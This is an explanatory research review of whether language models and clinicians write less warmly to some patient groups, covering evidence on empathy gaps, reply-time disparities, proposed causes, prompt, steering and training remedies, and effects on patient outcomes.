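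Shetty and colleagues also found little warmth in written replies to patients. They coded 483 replies from a Pennsylvania health system to portal messages that contained an emotional opening, such as a fear or a health problem. Only 64 replies, or 13.2%, expressed empathy, even though "I'm sorry you have to deal with that" would have counted. When one patient wrote that months of pain were becoming unbearable, the clinician told them to come in and to call for an appointment. A model's colder messages may therefore still be warmer than what many patients receive now. That is a good argument for using the model, but it doesn't make it fair for the model to write more warmly to some patients than to others.

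There is much better evidence on how quickly care teams reply. Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, studied 341,836 patients who wrote to their primary care physician at a Massachusetts health system. The study measured speed and not tone, and it did not compare patients by education. But it shows how much a gap can depend on what researchers adjust for:

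| Shortfall in replies within one business day, compared with White patients | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 2.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Adjusted for patient characteristics, postcode and time of message | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Also adjusted for the clinic | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Also adjusted for the content of the message | About 1 point | About 1 point |

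Adjusting for content brings the comparison closer to one between patients with equal need, and a study of tone in real messages could make the same adjustment. Adjusting for the clinic is more debatable. If Hispanic patients more often attend slow clinics, they still wait longer, and comparing them only with other patients at the same clinic hides the longer wait.

### Proposed causes

Researchers have suggested that models learn stereotypes from their training text. Yao and colleagues suggest this for gender, because the text may portray women as more emotional, but they found no significant gender gap. To test the idea on education, researchers could take an open model with public training data and measure how warmly writers in that data address people with different levels of schooling. They could then train copies of the model on versions of the data with that pattern removed or reversed.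 If the gap in the model's warmth changed with the data, stereotypes would be a likely cause. Otherwise, the cause would have to be elsewhere, perhaps in the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

Another proposed cause is the more technical style that models use with educated patients. Writing to physicians the way doctors talk to each other can't be the whole explanation, since most of Claude's drop in warmth seems to come between high school and university. Besides holding the reading level fixed, researchers could add a line in which a patient who is a physician asks for plain language. If the message became simpler and warmer, the technical style would be responsible, but if it became simpler and no warmer, the model would be reacting to the patient's education in some other way.

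The outlook stated in the prompt could explain the differences between diagnoses but not the education gap, because patients with the same diagnosis and age had the same outlook at every level of education. All three causes are still conjecture. The outlook would be the easiest to check, by pairing the same diagnosis with a good outlook in some prompts and a bad outlook in others.

### Telling the model to ignore or use demographics

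The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Gabriel and colleagues had GPT-4 answer real mental health posts, with instructions either to ignore the writer's race, gender and age or to use them.

Telling GPT-4 to ignore demographics did not remove the racial gap. Its replies to Black writers still scored lower for emotional reactions than those to White writers (p < 0.02), and lower for overall empathy than those to writers of unknown race (p < 0.01). This would be expected if part of the gap came from what people wrote, which the instruction doesn't change. When told to use demographics, GPT-4 showed no significant racial gap.

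Results differed for other models. GPT-3.5 had significant gaps with both instructions. Mental-LLaMA, a smaller model trained on mental health text, had no significant gaps when told to ignore demographics, the instruction that failed with GPT-4. A prompt that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used with another.

Even the result for GPT-4 doesn't show that the gap closed. There were only 47 posts by apparently White writers and 253 by Black writers. If scores for emotional reactions have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is plausible when most replies score 1 or 2, the standard error of the gap is:

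0.5 × √(1 ÷ 253 + 1 ÷ 47) ≈ 0.08

A gap must then exceed about 0.16 to be significant. If it fell from 0.18 with an ordinary prompt to 0.14 with the corrective one, it would go from significant to non-significant, although the improvement was only 0.04. Researchers need to test the change itself before claiming that the prompt helped. To claim that it closed the gap, they need to choose the largest gap they would accept and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 0.05 in either direction, that would take about 770 posts from each group, even if the observed gap were zero.

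A remedy can also reduce a gap by making everyone's replies colder. Gabriel and colleagues' appendix gives average scores for emotional reactions in a small set of posts, probably fewer than 50, for which GPT-4 had inferred the writer's gender:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore demographics | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Use demographics | 1.45 | 1.30 |

In these posts, warmth was lower for both genders and the gap between them was wider with the instruction that left no significant racial gap. The gender gap was not significant and, with so few posts, may be due to chance. But reducing the gap for one attribute could plausibly widen it for another, so researchers should check every attribute and the overall level of warmth.

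### Changing the model itself

Prompts are an imprecise way to control tone. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as fragile and lacking a scale for setting the strength of a style. Further training gives better control but costs more.

Activation steering offers such a scale by changing the model's internal calculations as it writes. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried it on three small open models in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*. For emotional reactions, they had each model process 100 replies that expressed some warmth and 100 that expressed none, and recorded its internal state at the end of each reply. They used the difference between the two sets' average states as a "direction" for warmth, which they could add or subtract while the model wrote new replies.

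Adding the direction raised emotional reaction scores by only 0.08 to 0.12 on EPITOME's 0-to-2 scale, while subtracting it lowered them by 0.22 to 0.29. When Ha and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 towards asking more questions, its exploration score rose by 0.57, but its emotional reaction score fell by 0.23. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) also reports that this kind of steering shifts automated empathy scores at most partially.

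Steering may not be enough to close gaps between patients. When Ha and colleagues told the models to take on different personas, empathy scores changed considerably, but the three empathy directions accounted for only about 3% of the change in the models' internal states (measured by its squared size). These personas described the writer of the reply, not the patient. If descriptions of patients work similarly, steering could raise the scores of a group that gets colder replies without undoing most of the description's effect on the model's internal states.

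Further training is the other option. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, asked models to name the emotions of a person in a short description, then swapped the person's gender. They tried to correct Mistral 7B by telling it to "Disregard any gender bias you have", by giving it worked examples, and by training it on pairs of descriptions that differed only in gender but had the same emotion labels. They conclude that reducing bias meaningfully requires training.

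That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because there was little bias to remove. Before any correction, only one of the 26 emotions differed significantly by gender in Mistral's answers, which is about what chance would produce. The study also concerns reading emotions rather than writing warmly. Still, its training method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could train a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the patient's education, with replies that are equally warm but keep their different reading levels.

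### Effects on patients

Patients of more empathetic doctors tend to do better. *Factors associated with empathy among medical students* describes a study by Hojat and colleagues in which 56% of diabetes patients whose doctors scored high on empathy had their blood sugar under control, compared with 40% of those whose doctors scored low. For cholesterol, the figures were 59% and 44%. This doesn't show that empathy caused the difference, because empathetic doctors may also be more thorough or have different patients. The patients may also have seen their doctors for years, whereas the ETH Zurich gap is in the wording of a single message.

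It isn't clear which kind of empathy matters, either. Surchat, Carrard and colleagues (2022) note in *Impact of physician empathy on patient outcomes* that no earlier study had compared how affective, cognitive and behavioural empathy relate to patients' outcomes. A gap in affective warmth alone might have little effect if patients benefit mainly from having their situation understood, but it could matter more if they trust a message because it sounds warm.

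None of this evidence shows whether half a point on a three-point scale changes patients' trust or whether they take their tablets. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to receive one of two messages with the same facts and reading level but different warmth, then measuring their trust, anxiety and adherence. With the usual 80% power, detecting a large effect, such as a rise in adherence from 40% to 56%, would take about 150 patients in each group. One message probably has a much smaller effect, and detecting a rise from 50% to 53% would take about 4,350 patients in each group. A trial that size would be practical only for a large health system, but these systems already send enough messages to run one.
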